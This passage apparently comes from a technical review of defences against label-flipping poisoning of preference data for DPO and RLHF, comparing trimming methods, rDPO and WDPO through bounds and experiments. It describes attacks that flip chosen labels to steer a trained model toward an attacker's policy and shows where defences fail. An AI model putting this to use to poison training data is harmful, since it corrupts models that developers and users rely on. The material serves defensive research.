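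Soft-Trim-K keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight. The pair ranked $j$ among the top $K$ gets the weight

$$e^{-(K+1-j)/\tau},$$

and every other pair has weight 1. In the main experiment, $K$ is 48,000 and τ is 20,000. The highest-scoring pair then has a weight of 0.09, the weights rise to almost 1 at the cutoff, and the top 48,000 pairs keep about 38% of their total weight. This loses less honest information than deletion but leaves the attacker more influence.

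Yang and colleagues bound how far the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data can lie from the gradient on the full clean data. Arrange the scores in descending order as $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \ldots$ and let $\delta = s_{(K+1)}$ be the largest score left after trimming. For $N$ pairs, their closed-form bound is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + \frac{K\delta}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The last term covers flips among the pairs that remain. The other two cover the bias from trimming, which would exist even without an attack.

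For ordinary DPO, the corresponding bound takes one line to derive. Each flip shifts the average gradient by $s_i/N$, so $K$ flips shift it by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}.$$

This is the first term of the bound for Trim-K, so the guarantee for the defended model is never better than that for the undefended one, and it is worse whenever δ is above zero.

Trimming can raise the bound even on a dataset that suits the defence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 0.2, the others have 0.05, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. The bound is 0.020 without trimming and 0.031 with it. Flipping a high-scoring pair shifts the gradient by the pair's full score, but deleting the pair removes a gradient that could be almost as long, and the closed formula uses that worst case.

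### Can the sharper analysis rescue the bound?

Yang and colleagues also state a tighter version of the bound, which replaces the first two terms with the actual bias from trimming. That bias can be small if the deleted pairs carry roughly the same information as the others. In the example, Trim-K would have the better bound if its bias were below 0.0144. But the defender needs the clean labels to calculate the bias, and the paper doesn't report its value for any of its datasets.

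Nor does curvature settle the matter. To turn a gradient error into a limit on how far the trained parameters can move, the analysis assumes that training stays within a bounded region and divides by the smallest curvature of the loss there. Trimming can raise or lower this curvature. The resulting limit is also very loose in the main experiment, which has 384 features, β = 1 and a flip budget of 48,000 out of 160,000 pairs:

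- Flips among the remaining pairs contribute $48{,}000\,\delta/112{,}000$, or $0.43\,\delta$, to the gradient bound.
- The logistic loss has a curvature factor of at most ¼, and no remaining feature difference is longer than δ. If training can move all 384 parameters, the curvature in the weakest direction is at most $\delta^2/(4 \times 384)$.
- Dividing gives at least $658/\delta$. Since δ can't exceed 2, the limit on parameter movement is at least 329, even if trimming causes no bias at all.

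In the experiment itself, Trim-K ended about 8 away from the clean parameters under one attack and about 32 away under another.

Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ increases the curvature by λ but pulls the model away from the clean DPO solution. This can improve the limit, but ordinary DPO can use the same penalty, so any resulting gain isn't a reason to prefer trimming. Yang and colleagues caution that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods, so the case for trimming has to rest on experiments.

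### What trimming did in experiments

The main experiment used the Stanford Human Preferences data, with features from a small frozen language model, and flipped 30% of the labels. The top-impact attack flips the labels of the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack uses the greedy method to steer the model towards a chosen policy. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, over 100 possible answers per prompt, so lower values mean a closer match to that policy.

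| Method | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

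Trim-K's excellent result against the top-impact attack follows almost directly from the setup, because the attacker flips exactly the pairs that the defender deletes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding those pairs, and Trim-K has the same divergence on clean data with the same $K$.

Under the targeted attack, which is a fairer test, plain trimming did worse than no defence. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, so it left most of the attack in place while deleting many honest labels that opposed it. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which reduced the figure from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118.

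rDPO, the correction for random flips, had the correct flip rate and was by far the best method against random flips. Against the targeted attack, it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO. This is direct evidence that a correction for random flips can amplify chosen ones. WDPO, which its designers built for shifts in the data rather than flips, came closest to the clean policy under the targeted attack. But its divergence was 0.096 without any attack, so it seems to learn less from the labels whether they are true or false.

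The penalty may work for a similar reason. The attacker aimed for the clean solution reflected through the reference model, a point 40.3 away from the clean parameters. The reference model, halfway between the two, was therefore about 20.2 away. Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 away, so by this measure a developer who skipped DPO and kept the reference model would have ended up slightly closer. The researchers had also trained the reference model on clean labels for the same pairs, and a real defender wouldn't have those labels.

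To test whether it matters which pairs Trim-K removes, a control experiment deleted the same number of pairs at random, with the same penalty. Under the targeted attack, random deletion gave a divergence 0.009 higher than Trim-K's, but it did better than Trim-K on clean data and under random flips. Trim-K's scores therefore carry some useful information about flips chosen by an attacker, but using them reduces accuracy when there are no such flips.

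Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, using a reference model whose parameters were all zero. Here the divergence covers only the two answers in each held-out pair, so the values aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
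| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At a poisoning budget of 5%, the share that RankPoison flipped, the penalty at least roughly doubled the divergence. At 30%, the penalty greatly reduced the divergence, and trimming reduced it by at most another 0.004. The attack also ended further from its target at low budgets, which partly explains why undefended DPO did well there.

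A defender has to guess $K$. With 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues selected the assumed budget that worked best for each method on held-out data. For plain trimming, this was nearly always zero, which means no trimming, while for the versions with a penalty it was mostly 32%. Only 15 of the 36 selected budgets were at least as large as the true number of flips, as the guarantee requires. Selecting the budget also required the clean policy for comparison.

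The nonlinear policies were small networks on top of frozen features, with 32 inputs, eight hidden units and 272 parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the average divergence was 0.213 for DPO alone and 0.141 for DPO with the penalty. Adding Trim-K raised the divergence to 0.297 without the penalty but lowered it to 0.115 with the penalty. Because the effect of a flip changes during training in these networks, the researchers also recalculated the scores every 500 steps, which lowered the 0.115 to 0.106. The pattern matches the linear experiments, but the proof doesn't cover these networks.

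### Bounds on lost reward

A guarantee can limit how much reward the final policy loses instead of comparing parameters. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove such limits against an attacker who inspects the dataset and can change both the labels and features of up to a fraction ε of the pairs. Yang and colleagues list this work under random noise, but it also covers flips an attacker chooses.

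The method also trims, but by how badly a pair fits instead of by its score. It looks for the reward weights $w$ and the set $S$ of $(1-\varepsilon)N$ pairs that together give

$$\max_{w}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{i \in S}\log\sigma(y_i\, w\cdot d_i).$$

Finding the exact maximum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the weights and selecting the pairs they fit best. *RLHFPoison* tested a simpler, related procedure that discarded high-loss pairs once, and it removed only part of the attack's effect. The alternating procedure may discard honest minority labels and keep flipped ones, but the theory bounds the total damage from both errors.

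A second algorithm then uses the estimated rewards to choose a policy. When the data cover some possibilities poorly, it considers a whole set of plausible reward functions and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. The proofs assume that rewards and the transitions between steps are linear in known features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They also require the data to cover enough of the feature space:

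| Coverage assumption | How the lost reward grows with ε | Loss at ε = 1%, relative to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: comparisons in every feature direction | Almost in proportion to ε | About 36% |
| Low relative condition number: a much weaker requirement | Fourth root of ε, when ε is small | 71% |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio: another measure of how well the data cover the target policy | Square root of ε | 50% |

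*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) takes up the same problem for several agents.

These results describe how the loss grows but leave out constants, so they don't certify a particular dataset. Their dependence on the number of features $d$ is also a serious obstacle for language models. For a single-step problem, the square-root bound grows as $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Under the paper's assumptions, no policy can lose more than $2\sqrt{d}$ in reward, so if the missing constants are set to 1, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $4/d^2$. With the 4,096 features of Llama-2-7b, that is about one label in four million, or less than one flip in any of the preference datasets described here.
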